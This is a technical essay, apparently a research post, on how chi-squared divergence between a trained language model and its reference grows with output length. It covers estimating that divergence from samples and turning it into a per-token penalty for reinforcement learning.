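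Reinforcement learning, at least in these models, seems to change a few tokens considerably and leave most of them almost alone. Chi-squared still compounds, because the number of changed positions grows with length, but the rate is different. Suppose 20 positions in 1,000 differ, and at each of them P turns an even choice into 0.84 against 0.16. KL is 5.1, about the same as for 1,000 slightly different tokens. Chi-squared is only about 2,000, a tenth of its value in that case, because no ratio can exceed 2 when Q gives each option a probability of 0.5. The Qwen team found that training mostly moved probability among tokens that the base model already favoured, which suggests that many of the real changes are similarly mild.

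But their measurements can't rule out the other kind. The token that goes from 10⁻⁶ to 0.01 has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.0035, and their analysis of individual tokens counts anything below 0.01 as low divergence. They also left each model's least likely tokens out of most of their divergences. The sparsity persisted when they used estimates of the full distributions, but Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded, so it would still hide most of a rare token's effect on chi-squared.

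They also found the largest average differences near the start of an answer, with a smaller rise near the end, so projecting from the opening tokens alone would tend to overstate the growth.

### When the difference depends on context

All the projections so far assume that c doesn't depend on the prefix. The easiest case without that assumption is a Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on the current one. Let $P_{ij}$ be P's probability of writing token j after token i, and $Q_{ij}$ the same for Q. Put the numbers

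$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}^2}{Q_{ij}}$$

in a matrix. The average of W² under Q is a sum over all paths of tokens, and each path contributes a product of entries of M, one for each step. Multiplying M by itself repeatedly adds up these paths. If every token can eventually lead to every other, the sum ends up growing by a constant factor per token, namely the largest eigenvalue λ of M. The long-run growth rate of log(1 + χ²) is then log λ per token.

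Information theorists have known this for some time. Anantharam cites a 2001 paper by Rached, Alajaji and Campbell on Rényi divergence rates of Markov sources, as do Thierrin, Alajaji and Linder (2022) in *Rényi Cross-Entropy Measures for Common Distributions and Processes with Memory*.

Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, and Q always gives each of them 0.5. P gives them 0.6 and 0.4 after A, and 0.5 each after B. The models therefore differ only after A, where c is 0.04. The matrix is

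$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.32 \\ 0.50 & 0.50 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1.22 + \sqrt{1.22^2 - 4 \times 0.20}}{2} \approx 1.0248$$

In the long run, A makes up 5/9 of P's tokens, so P's average per-token chi-squared is 0.0222, which gives a growth factor of 1.0222 per token. This is only slightly below the true factor, but over 1,000 tokens it gives about 3.5 billion, while the true value is about 46 billion, 13 times as large.

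The tilted distribution from the previous section explains the gap. Tilted prefixes end in A about 62% of the time, compared with 56% for P and 50% for Q, and 0.621 × 0.04 is 0.0248. Because P produces A more often than Q does, it returns more often to the context where the two differ, and chi-squared gives extra weight to outputs in which this happens often. KL grows by 0.0112 per token, so log(1 + χ²) grows about 2.2 times as fast. Even when the differences are small, the ratio is not guaranteed to be two if they reinforce one another.

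Readers looking up these formulas should check which quantity a paper defines. *Information divergences of Markov chains and their applications* (2023) uses the name "Rényi divergence of Markov chains" for a quantity that averages a single step over a fixed distribution of states. With P's long-run distribution as the fixed distribution, that quantity equals log 1.0222 in this example, which differs from the growth rate of the sequence divergence.

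Some chains have parts that text can enter but never leave. A language model might switch into another language or get stuck repeating a phrase. Each part has its own largest eigenvalue, and the largest of these sets the long-run rate, as Anantharam and Thierrin and colleagues describe. This holds however rarely P enters that part, as long as it can. Suppose one output in a thousand, under both models, enters a mode where c is 0.05, while c is 0.01 in all other outputs. Projecting from P's average per-token chi-squared of 0.01004 gives about 22,000 at 1,000 tokens, but the true value is about 1.5 × 10¹⁸. The rare mode contributes more than everything else combined once the output is longer than about 180 tokens.

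Nobody can compute this eigenvalue for a full language model. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, treat language models as Markov chains whose state is the prompt and the last several tokens. But with a vocabulary of 50,000, even a two-token context has 2.5 billion states. The eigenvalue is more useful as a warning about averages, because it may depend entirely on a mode that P enters once in a thousand attempts, and a sample of ordinary outputs gives little information about that mode.

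### Divergences that stop growing

In some cases the length of the output doesn't matter at all. Suppose P writes whatever Q would write, except that it discards every output that fails some test. If Q's outputs pass with probability p, then W is 1/p for outputs that pass and zero for the rest. P only writes outputs that pass, so the average of W under P is 1/p, and

$$\chi^2 = \frac{1}{p} - 1, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \log\frac{1}{p}$$

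for ten tokens or ten thousand. A test that half of Q's outputs pass gives a chi-squared of 1, and a test that one in a hundred passes gives 99. Here log W has no spread, so log(1 + χ²) equals KL.

P and Q can still differ at thousands of tokens. If the test is whether the final answer is right, every step of the reasoning slightly changes the chance of passing. These differences don't keep compounding because the product $W_t$ equals the chance that Q would pass from the current prefix, divided by p. That chance is at most 1, so $W_t$ can't exceed 1/p, and early increases leave less room for later ones. This holds only for exact filtering. Training a new model to imitate the filtered outputs introduces small errors at each token, which have no such cap.

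A similar limit applies whenever the sequence ratio has a cap. If W is never more than n, its average under P is at most n, so chi-squared is at most n − 1. The best-known example is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from Q and returns the one with the highest reward. Rank Q's outputs by reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Balasundaram and Rameshwar give the density of the winner's rank y as $n y^{n-1}$, which is also its ratio W and never exceeds n. Averaging W² gives

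$$\chi^2 = \int_0^1 n^2 y^{2n-2}\,dy - 1 = \frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}$$

or roughly n/2 for large n. (Real outputs come in discrete steps, which makes the value slightly smaller.) For n = 16, chi-squared is 7.3.

The following table collects several ways in which P can reach a KL of about 5.

| How P differs from Q | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps one output in 150 | 5.0 | 149 |
| Returns the best of 406 outputs | 5.0 | 202 |
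| Turns 20 even choices into 0.84 against 0.16 | 5.1 | 2,000 |
| Turns 1,000 even choices into 0.55 against 0.45 | 5.0 | 21,000 |
| Uses a pet word 100 times too often, over 13,900 tokens | 5.0 | 10⁵⁹ |

We can therefore infer very little about chi-squared from a KL value alone, beyond the lower limit in the first row. Chi-squared explodes only when differences accumulate over many tokens without a cap or when there are tokens that Q almost never writes. Both conditions hold in the last row.

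Best-of-n also shows that two methods can look equivalent under KL but not under chi-squared. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) compared it with the best possible model under a KL limit. They assumed a reward that adds up over tokens and independent tokens, acknowledging that independence is a simplification. To keep KL at about δ per token as the length m grows, n has to grow as exp(mδ). They proved that the KL divergence between the two methods, divided by m, then goes to zero. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to Markov chains. But by the formula above, log(1 + χ²) grows at a rate of δ per token for best-of-n, while for the KL-limited model with independent tokens the rate is about 2δ when δ is small. At 1,000 tokens and δ = 0.005, the two values of log(1 + χ²) differ by about 5.

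### What a fixed budget allows per token

The projection also works backwards. To keep chi-squared at or below a budget B over T tokens, solve for c:

$$c = (1+B)^{1/T} - 1 \;\approx\; \frac{\log(1+B)}{T}$$

| Tokens | c for χ² ≤ 1 | c for χ² ≤ 100 | c for χ² ≤ 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0070 | 0.047 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.00069 | 0.0046 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0.000069 | 0.00046 | 0.0014 |
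| 37,100 | 0.000019 | 0.00012 | 0.00037 |

A budget of 1 is not especially strict, since the inequality in the first section then lets the average of any quantity move by up to one standard deviation. Over 1,000 tokens, though, it leaves only about 0.0007 per token, enough for P to turn an even choice into 0.513 against 0.487. Over 37,100 tokens, P can shift an even choice only to 0.502 against 0.498. Raising the budget from 1 to 100 allows less than seven times as much divergence per token, because the amount per token grows with the logarithm of one plus the budget.

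If the models differ at only 20 of the 1,000 positions, each of those positions can have a chi-squared of 0.035 before the total reaches 1. For example, Q could assign two options a probability of 0.5 each while P assigns one of them about 0.59. If P assigns one of them a probability of 1 instead, that position alone brings the total to 1.

These figures guarantee the total only if the chi-squared divergence stays within them at every prefix. Keeping the average over prefixes within them is not enough, for the reasons that the Markov examples illustrate. Differences of this size are also easy to overlook. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about an eighth of chi-squared when both are small, so a Jensen–Shannon value of 0.0001, which most people would call near zero, corresponds to a chi-squared of about 0.0008, which is already over the budget for 1,000 tokens.

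### Outputs of different lengths

Real outputs vary in length. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) notes that KL is still the expected sum of the per-token values. If the per-token value is a constant k, KL is k times the mean length. Chi-squared depends much more on the longest outputs than on the mean length.

Suppose both models have the same fixed chance of stopping after each token, and c is 0.01 at every token until they stop. If the mean length is 50 tokens, chi-squared is 1.0, compared with 0.64 if every output had exactly 50. At a mean of 100 tokens it is 100, and at a mean of 101 or more it is infinite, because the average squared ratio then grows with each token at least as fast as the chance of reaching that token shrinks. A maximum length makes chi-squared finite but not small. With a mean of 1,000 tokens and a maximum of 32,768, KL is still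 5.0, but chi-squared is about 10¹²⁷. Almost all of it comes from outputs at or near the maximum, although an output from P has only about a 6 in 10¹⁵ chance of reaching the maximum.

Chi-squared can be large even when two models give every word the same probability and differ only in when they stop. If Q stops with probability 0.01 at each step and P with probability 0.005, P's outputs are twice as long on average. KL is 0.31, but chi-squared is infinite without a maximum length and about 130 with a maximum of 32,768 tokens. Training a model to reason for longer could have this effect by itself.

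Reasoning models reach their length limits far more often than these simple stopping rules suggest. *DoubtLess* reports that 13% of its AIME 2025 runs with ordinary decoding hit a limit of 32,768 tokens. Length also varies between answers to the same question. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) reports that one model answered the same AIME problem once in 3,725 tokens and once in 27,724.

The same imbalance appears when averaging over prompts. Suppose that 99 of 100 prompts have answers of 100 tokens and one has an answer of 1,000, all with the 0.55/0.45 difference. The average chi-squared is 211, and the one long answer accounts for 99% of it. For KL, the long answer accounts for 9%. If both models receive the same random prompts, the average chi-squared is exactly the chi-squared divergence between their prompt-and-answer pairs. Averaging log(1 + χ²) instead gives a steadier number that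 describes a typical prompt better, but this number is not the divergence between the pairs, and the guarantee from the first section doesn't apply to it.

Incorrect answers may also be overrepresented among the long ones. For all seven models whose figures Wang and colleagues compare, incorrect attempts were longer on average than correct ones. Incorrect attempts averaged 39,900 tokens and correct ones 18,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol Max, and the averages for GLM 5.1 were 62,100 and 18,200. If two models differ even slightly at each token, an average chi-squared over such a set of problems would mostly measure how they differ when they fail.

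## Estimating the divergence from samples

The chi-squared values so far came from models simple enough to solve on paper. For real language models, the divergence has to be estimated from samples. Sampling works well for KL, but for chi-squared it works on short outputs and fails on long ones. The failure is easy to miss because the estimate still looks reasonable.

### Two estimators and their errors

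Generate n outputs, score each one under both models to get its sequence ratio W, and take an average. The two forms of the definition give two versions:

$$\hat\chi^2_P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W(y_i) - 1 \;\;\text{with outputs from } P, \qquad \hat\chi^2_Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W(y_i)^2 - 1 \;\;\text{with outputs from } Q$$

Both estimators are unbiased, meaning they would be right on average over many repetitions. The usual KL estimator is the average of log W over outputs from P.

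The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of one term divided by √n. For the first estimator, a term is W and the outputs come from P. Its variance depends on the average of W² under P, which equals the average of W³ under Q. For the second, a term is W² under Q, so its variance depends on the average of W⁴. (Chi-squared is itself the variance of W under Q, so the second estimator has the usual difficulty of estimating a variance, which depends on the fourth moment.)

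$$\mathrm{Var}_P(W) = \mathbb{E}_Q[W^3] - (1+\chi^2)^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_Q(W^2) = \mathbb{E}_Q[W^4] - (1+\chi^2)^2$$

When tokens are independent, these higher moments multiply from token to token, as the second moment does. In the running example, the token ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, each with probability 0.5 under Q. The per-token moments are

$$\tfrac{1.1^2+0.9^2}{2} = 1.01, \qquad \tfrac{1.1^3+0.9^3}{2} = 1.03, \qquad \tfrac{1.1^4+0.9^4}{2} = 1.0601$$

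Over 1,000 tokens they become about 2.1 × 10⁴, 6.9 × 10¹² and 2.2 × 10²⁵. A relative standard error of 10% requires n to be 100 times the variance of one term divided by the square of the true value:

$$n_P \approx 100\left(\frac{1.03}{1.01^2}\right)^{1000} \approx 1.6\times 10^{6}, \qquad n_Q \approx 100\left(\frac{1.0601}{1.01^2}\right)^{1000} \approx 5\times 10^{18}$$

For KL, the variance of log W adds across tokens instead of multiplying. Each token contributes 0.00997, so the total for 1,000 tokens is 9.97, and a 10% error requires n = 100 × 9.97 / 5.008², or about 40 samples. The same calculation at other lengths gives the following sample sizes.

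| Tokens | KL, outputs from P | Chi-squared, outputs from P | Chi-squared, outputs from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,000 | 1,100 | 5,200 |
| 100 | 400 | 410 | 11,500 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 1.6 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10,000 | 4 | 9 × 10⁴³ | 10¹⁶⁹ |

KL gets easier to estimate as outputs get longer, because its mean and variance both grow in proportion to length. Chi-squared is no harder to estimate than KL up to about 100 tokens, but soon after that it becomes practically impossible to estimate. Sampling from P is never worse than sampling from Q, because the average of W⁴ under Q is at least as large as the average of W³. The main reason to sample from Q is that the same outputs can be reused for many trained models.

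When output length is random, the P-based estimator can have infinite variance even if chi-squared is small. In the previous section's example, both models stop with the same fixed probability after each token, and chi-squared is about 1.0 at a mean length of 50 tokens. Each additional token multiplies the third moment by 1.03 and the probability of reaching that length by 0.98. The product of these factors is more than 1, so the variance is infinite unless there is a maximum length.

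### Why a small sample looks fine

A typical 1,000-token output from P contains the favoured option, to which P gives probability 0.55, about 550 times, which makes W about 150. But the mean of W is about 21,000. About half of that mean comes from outputs that contain the favoured option at least 599 times, where W is 2.8 million or more. About one in a thousand outputs from P contains it that often.

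In 55% of samples of 100 outputs from P, no output contains the favoured option 590 times or more. The estimates from these samples average about 5,700, with a reported standard error of about 2,600. A reader of "5,700 ± 2,600" would rule out the true value of 21,000, which is almost six standard errors away. The true standard error for a sample of 100 is about 262,000. The reported one is a hundred times too small because it is calculated from the same outputs as the estimate, and the missing outputs would have raised both.

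Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove a general version of this. For any tolerance, they give a sample size by which the estimated variance will very probably have fallen below the tolerance, however different the two distributions are. The sample size needed for an accurate estimate has no such limit, so a small estimated variance can't show that the estimate has converged. The sample size in their theorem is astronomically large, so the theorem matters more as a proof of principle. In their example, which amounts to 100 two-option tokens where one option has probability 0.5 under Q and 0.7 under P, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small from the first sample to the millionth and was misleading about the actual error.

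### Warning signs

Some samples show that the estimate is unreliable. If one of 100 outputs has W = 2.8 million, it adds 28,000 to the estimate, raising it from several thousand to over 30,000. That one output then accounts for more than four-fifths of the sum. So it's worth plotting the estimate as samples accumulate and checking how much of the total comes from the largest term. Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend the second check. They divide the largest weight by the sum of the weights, average this share over repeated samples of the same size, and accept the sample size only if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01.

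Effective sample size summarises the same information. It is the number of equally weighted samples that a set of unequally weighted ones is worth:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of the i-th sample. ESS equals n when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 when a single weight dominates. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo et al., 2025) uses ESS divided by n to check whether training data still resemble what the current model would write. For the P-based estimator, the weights are the sequence ratios W, and the estimated relative standard error is √(1/ESS − 1/n). A 10% error therefore corresponds to an ESS of about 100.

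When n outputs from Q are weighted by W, n divided by the effective sample size (ESS) is an estimate of 1 + χ². The ESS is at least 1, so this estimate is at most n. With a thousand outputs, the estimated χ² can't exceed 999, however large the true value is.

A low ESS is a reliable sign of trouble, but a high one doesn't prove that the estimate is accurate. In the first section's example, P writes a certain kind of output with probability 0.001 and Q with probability 10⁻¹². About 90% of the time, a sample of 100 outputs from P contains none of that kind. Every W is then 0.999, so no output stands out, the estimate never jumps, and ESS is 100, the maximum. The estimated chi-squared is −0.001, while the true value is about a million. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample to their own diagnostic, in which the target distribution gives probability 1/2 to one point that the sampling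 distribution almost never produces.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes a version of ESS based on the KL divergence of the normalised weights from equal weights. This version is less sensitive to one large weight, but it too depends only on the sampled outputs.

Samples from Q allow one more check with no extra work. W averages exactly 1 under Q, so a sample whose average is far from 1 has missed something important. In the 1,000-token example, a typical output from Q has a W of about 0.007, and the average over an ordinary sample falls well short of 1. As before, a sample can pass the check and still badly underestimate chi-squared. If a phrase appears in 1% of P's outputs and in one in a million of Q's, a sample without the phrase has an average W of 0.99, while chi-squared is about 100.

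### Does the sample size depend on KL or on chi-squared?

Importance sampling estimates the average of a quantity g under P from n outputs of Q by averaging W times g, where W is an output's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. If g is always 1, the right answer is 1 and the variance of the estimate is χ²/n. For that variance to be small, n has to be many times χ².

Chatterjee and Diaconis found that the necessary sample size is closer to exp(KL). Let n = exp(KL + t) for some t ≥ 0, write $I_n$ for the estimate and I for the true average, and let ‖g‖ be the root-mean-square of g under P. They prove that

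$$\mathbb{E}\,|I_n - I| \;\le\; \|g\|\left(e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{\Pr\nolimits_P\!\left(\log W > \mathrm{KL} + t/2\right)}\right)$$

Conversely, if n = exp(KL − t) and t is well above the usual variation in log W, the estimate for g = 1 will very probably be far below 1. One of their examples is a binomial distribution, which also describes the number of favoured options in the running example. At 10,000 tokens, exp(KL) is about 6 × 10²¹, while chi-squared is about 10⁴³.

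The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. Variance is the average squared error, so a few enormous errors can dominate it even if they are very rare. Chatterjee and Diaconis bound the average absolute error, which is closer to the error a person with a single sample will see. A sample far smaller than the chi-squared divergence can therefore give an accurate estimate nearly every time, even though the estimate's variance is large.

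But exp(KL) is not a safe sample size in itself. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) sharpens the result by showing that, as problems get harder, the relative error of the estimate goes to zero if and only if W/n goes to zero under the target distribution. So n has to be much larger than nearly every W that P produces, not just a typical one. At 1,000 tokens, exp(KL) is 150, but the standard deviation of log W is 3.2, and one output in twenty has a W above about 27,000. This is already more than the chi-squared value of 21,000, so at this length the KL-based result reduces the number of samples needed very little. The reduction becomes large only on longer outputs, because KL and log(1 + χ²) grow in proportion to length, while the spread of log W grows with the square root of length.

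In *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), the leading term of the error bound also shrinks slowly, in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that term takes 16 times as many samples.

The results above concern averages under P. For estimating chi-squared itself, the target is the tilted distribution, proportional to P²/Q, because its outputs determine the mean of W. If R is the tilted distribution of whole outputs, the sample-size threshold is exp(KL(R‖P)) for outputs from P and exp(KL(R‖Q)) for outputs from Q. At 1,000 tokens, these are about 130 and 4 × 10⁸. Allowing for the spread, estimates from P's outputs probably become usable at tens of thousands of samples. With 22,000 samples, about 5% of the true value still comes from outputs so extreme that any one of them would by itself push the estimate above the truth. The variance formula's figure of 1.6 million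 is therefore cautious but not unreasonable.

The gap can be far wider. In the previous section's example, P uses a word 100 times as often as Q, and chi-squared over 1,000 tokens is about 17,000. Most of that comes from outputs that use the word about ten times, and P writes an output with ten or more uses about once in 4 × 10¹⁶ attempts. The variance formula requires about 10²⁹⁴ outputs from P, while exp(KL(R‖P)) is about 3 × 10¹⁵. Nobody can generate either number of outputs, so the difference has no practical importance. An estimate from 1,000 outputs would usually be around 50.

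### Working in logarithms

The simplest remedy addresses only numerical overflow. It subtracts the largest log W from the log W of each output, averages the exponentials of the results, takes the logarithm of that average, and adds the largest value back. This gives the logarithm of the average W. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar precaution in training code by exponentiating only at the last step.

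Taking the logarithm of an estimate of 1 + χ² tends to give too low a value, however, because the average of a logarithm is never above the logarithm of the average. With one output per estimate, the average result is exactly the KL divergence. The average rises towards log(1 + χ²) as the number of outputs n grows, but for long outputs it is still too low at realistic sample sizes. The result is best reported as a lower bound.

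A riskier approach is to assume that log W follows a bell curve and use the previous section's formula, adding half the sample variance of log W to its mean. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) makes a related approximation when comparing nearby models, taking half the variance of their log-ratio as the KL divergence. In the 1,000-token example, the bell-curve formula would give chi-squared to within about 25% from 1,000 outputs of P, while direct averaging needs far more outputs for similar accuracy. But this accuracy depends entirely on log W following a bell curve. For the model with the overused word, the formula gives a chi-squared of about 3 even with the exact mean and variance, while the true value is 17,000.

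### Averaging over the next token exactly

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes an estimator that uses the whole next-token distribution instead of only the sampled token. It computes the per-token KL divergence over the full vocabulary at each prefix in a sampled output and adds up the results. The estimate is unbiased and never negative, and it requires little extra computation compared with running the model. In the running example, every prefix has the same per-token KL, so a single output gives the exact answer.

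Amini and colleagues tested the method on a GPT-2 model before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews. The KL divergence was 6.76, which implies that chi-squared between these two small models, averaged over the prompts, is at least 860. The new method reduced the standard deviation of a one-sample KL estimate from 0.16 to 0.11. A common alternative, which adds 1/W − 1 to each log W, did much worse, with an estimate of 6.28 and a standard deviation of 2.54. Amini and colleagues attribute this to huge values of 1/W on reviews that are likely under the original model but that the fine-tuned one almost never writes. The variance of 1/W under P is the chi-squared divergence of Q from P, so adding this term makes KL harder to estimate when chi-squared is large.

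Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, show that the method of Amini and colleagues doesn't always reduce the variance, contrary to the original claim. Averaging makes each token's term less noisy, but it can also remove a cancellation between the terms. In their tests with real models, exact averaging helped in every configuration, and one sample with it was worth up to 17 ordinary ones. They tested seven quantities, including entropy and KL but not chi-squared. When the divergence serves as a training penalty, the accuracy of its gradient matters too, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that an accurate value for KL doesn't ensure an accurate gradient.

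The exact rule from the second section also gives an estimator for chi-squared. For each output sampled from P, the estimator sums $W_{t-1} c_t$ over every prefix, where $W_{t-1}$ is the prefix ratio and $c_t$ is the per-token chi-squared, and then averages these sums over the outputs. Computing $c_t$ over the whole vocabulary removes the noise from the choice of the current token, but the noise from earlier tokens remains because they determine $W_{t-1}$. In the 1,000-token example, $c_t$ is 0.01 everywhere, so only the prefix ratios vary. The necessary sample falls by about two-thirds, from 1.6 million to about 530,000, but it still grows exponentially with length.

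The work of Re and colleagues suggests an improvement. In their framework, one guesses what the final quantity will be from each prefix, and the better the guess, the lower the variance. A perfect guess removes it entirely. For chi-squared, a natural guess is the prefix ratio times a constant growth factor γ for every token still to come. The estimate from one output then becomes

$$1+\hat\chi^2 \;=\; \gamma^T + \sum_{t=1}^{T} W_{t-1}\,\gamma^{\,T-t}\,(1 + c_t - \gamma)$$

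This estimator is unbiased for any γ chosen in advance. Setting γ = 1 gives the previous estimator, while γ = 1.01 gives the exact answer in the running example, because every bracket is zero. With real models, $c_t$ varies, and each difference between $c_t$ and γ is again weighted by $W_{t-1}$.

### Sampling from the tilted distribution

Sampling from P fails because P rarely writes the outputs that matter. A sampler that leans towards them should do better. At each prefix, write $p_t$ and $q_t$ for the two models' next-token probabilities, and choose the next token v with probability

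$$r_t(v) = \frac{p_t(v)^2/q_t(v)}{1+c_t}$$

In code, this means doubling P's log-probabilities, subtracting Q's and normalising. The probabilities $r_t$ sum to 1 because $1 + c_t$ is the sum of $p_t^2/q_t$ over the vocabulary. Multiplying over all positions gives P²/Q for the whole output, so

$$1+\chi^2(P\|Q) = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+c_t)\Big]$$

This estimate depends only on the per-token divergences at each prefix of the sampled output, not on the sampled tokens' ratios. If $c_t$ is the same at every prefix, a single output gives the exact value. This is the case for the model with the overused word, for which sampling from P was impractical.

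The method also works when dependence on context is mild. In the previous section's Markov example, the models differ only after token A, and 1 + χ² is about 46 billion at 1,000 tokens. By the variance formula, estimating this to within a 10% error takes on the order of 10¹⁵ outputs from P but about 70 from the locally tilted sampler. Averaging the sum of log(1 + $c_t$) over the same outputs gives a lower bound on log(1 + χ²). Here the bound is 24.3 and the true value is 24.5, while KL alone gives a lower bound of 11.2.

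$r_t$ takes account of the current token only, so it doesn't favour early tokens that lead to large differences much later. Suppose, as before, that one output in a thousand from either model enters a mode where $c_t$ is 0.05 instead of 0.01. The locally tilted sampler enters it at the same rate. A sample of 100 outputs will usually miss the mode, and every output will then give exactly 21,000, with an error bar of zero, although the true value is 1.5 × 10¹⁸.

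Sequential Monte Carlo partly solves this. It generates many outputs in parallel, called particles, and gives each a running weight, here the product of the factors 1 + $c_t$ so far. When the effective sample size drops below a threshold, it draws a new set of particles from the old one, with probability proportional to weight, and gives them all the average weight. This copies high-weight prefixes and drops low-weight ones, which concentrates computation where the tilted distribution has most of its probability. A particle in the unusual mode gains about 4% in weight relative to the others with every token, so its copies eventually outnumber the rest. But at least one particle has to enter the mode first. The chance of that is about 1% with 10 particles and above 99% with 5,000, though even with 5,000 the estimate depends heavily on whether three or seven of them enter.

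*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides most of what an implementation needs. Its algorithm samples text in proportion to a chosen function of several models' probabilities and returns an unbiased estimate of that function's sum over all texts. With P²/Q as the function, the sum is 1 + χ². The paper also proves that a sampler of the form $r_t$ minimises the variance of each weight update. Its experiments combined models to get more accurate answers, rather than to estimate divergence. They used the minimum, product, average and maximum of the models' probabilities, with 10 particles by default.

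Other recent work applies sequential Monte Carlo to sentence structure (*Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025)), grammar for language learners (*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026)) and high-reward answers (*Sampling for Quality* (2026)). Repeated copying leaves many particles with the same opening, so *Sampling for Quality* adds random revisions of the text to restore variety. None of these papers estimates chi-squared, and there seems to be no published test of using the method to do so. A first test could use pairs of small Markov models, whose true divergence is known from the eigenvalue calculation, and include a rare mode to see how many particles are needed to find it.

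## Building a per-token penalty for reinforcement learning

A training penalty has to work with small samples, though it doesn't require an accurate value of the divergence. Each training step uses one batch of outputs to estimate the gradient, which is the direction in which to change P's parameters to raise the average reward minus the penalty. For KL, a simple penalty on each token gives the right gradient. Chi-squared also has an exact per-token penalty, but its size depends on everything written before the token.

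### Why KL is easy

In reinforcement learning, P writes outputs, a reward model or a program scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If r is the reward of an output and $p_t$ is P's probability of token t given its prefix, the gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_P[r] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_P[\,r\,\nabla\log P\,] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\,r\sum_t \nabla\log p_t\Big]$$

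Each $\nabla\log p_t$ is the direction that makes token t more likely, and the reward is its weight.

A KL penalty subtracts β log $w_t$ from the reward at each token. The penalties in one output sum to β log W, and the average of log W is the KL divergence of the whole output. In the first section's three-token example, the ratios are 1.2, 1.5 and 1, so with β = 1 the penalties are 0.182, 0.405 and 0. They sum to 0.588, which is log 1.8. Each penalty can be computed from just the two models' probabilities for one token.

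A token can't affect the charges that came before it, so its term in the gradient doesn't need them. At a fixed prefix, $\nabla\log p_t$ averages zero over P's next token, because the probabilities always sum to 1. Multiplying it by anything that depends only on the prefix therefore adds noise and nothing else. Without those terms, the gradient is

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sum_t \nabla\log p_t \sum_{s\ge t}\log w_s\Big]$$

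According to *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, dropping the penalties on tokens before t removes almost half the terms. The penalties on later tokens have to stay, because the choice of token t changes which prefixes come next.

The penalties depend on P, so the KL gradient also includes the average of ∇log W over P's outputs. Since Q is fixed, this term equals the average of ∇log P, which is zero. Code can therefore treat the penalties as fixed rewards and still get the exact KL gradient.

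Some implementations differentiate each token's penalty separately, so the gradient for a token leaves out the penalties on later tokens. The same paper reports training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising KL. Gradients that included the later penalties reduced the divergence faster than the best version without them.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restores the KL penalties on later tokens in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the KL penalty from the reward before this normalisation made training collapse for all three models tested, so the method applies the penalties afterwards. The largest model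 then solved 64% of the AIME 2024 problems in at least one of 16 attempts, against 51% with the usual separate KL loss. A 4-billion-parameter model did worse than with the usual loss, at 41% against 47%, so correcting the penalty's gradient doesn't guarantee a better model.

### The exact charge for chi-squared

Chi-squared is the average of W − 1 over P's outputs, so the charges in an output should add up to W − 1. The running product $W_t$ starts at 1 and ends at W, and the total change is the sum of its changes at each token:

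$$W - 1 \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\,(W_t - W_{t-1}) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} W_{t-1}\,(w_t - 1)$$

The correct penalty at a token is therefore its local excess, $w_t - 1$, multiplied by $W_{t-1}$, the probability ratio of all the tokens before it. The local excess averages to the per-token chi-squared divergence $c_t$ over the tokens P might write after a given prefix, so the penalty averages to $W_{t-1}c_t$, as in the exact rule from the second section.

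In the three-token example, the penalties are 1 × 0.2, 1.2 × 0.5 and 1.8 × 0. They add up to 0.8, which is W − 1.

Chi-squared splits into per-token penalties, but each one scales with the running ratio over the preceding tokens. In the example where P raises the probability of the favoured option from 0.5 to 0.55, the penalty for choosing that option is 0.1 at the first token. At the thousandth token, it is about 15 after a typical prefix, where the running ratio is about 150, and 280,000 after a rare prefix, where the ratio is 2.8 million. The KL penalty is 0.095 in all three cases.

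We can still drop the earlier charges from a token's term in the gradient. The charges from token t onwards add up to

$$W - W_{t-1} \;=\; W_{t-1}\left(\frac{W}{W_{t-1}} - 1\right)$$

The earlier charges have gone from the sum, but the earlier ratios remain as a multiplier. For KL, nothing of the past remains.

A shortcut is to leave out the multiplier and penalise each token by $w_t - 1$. This relies on a first-order approximation. If every ratio is close to 1, the product of the ratios is about 1 plus the sum of each ratio's excess over 1. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approximation for a different purpose, to justify optimising rewards token by token. It keeps only the first-order term because the whole-output ratio has too large a range and too much variance to use directly.

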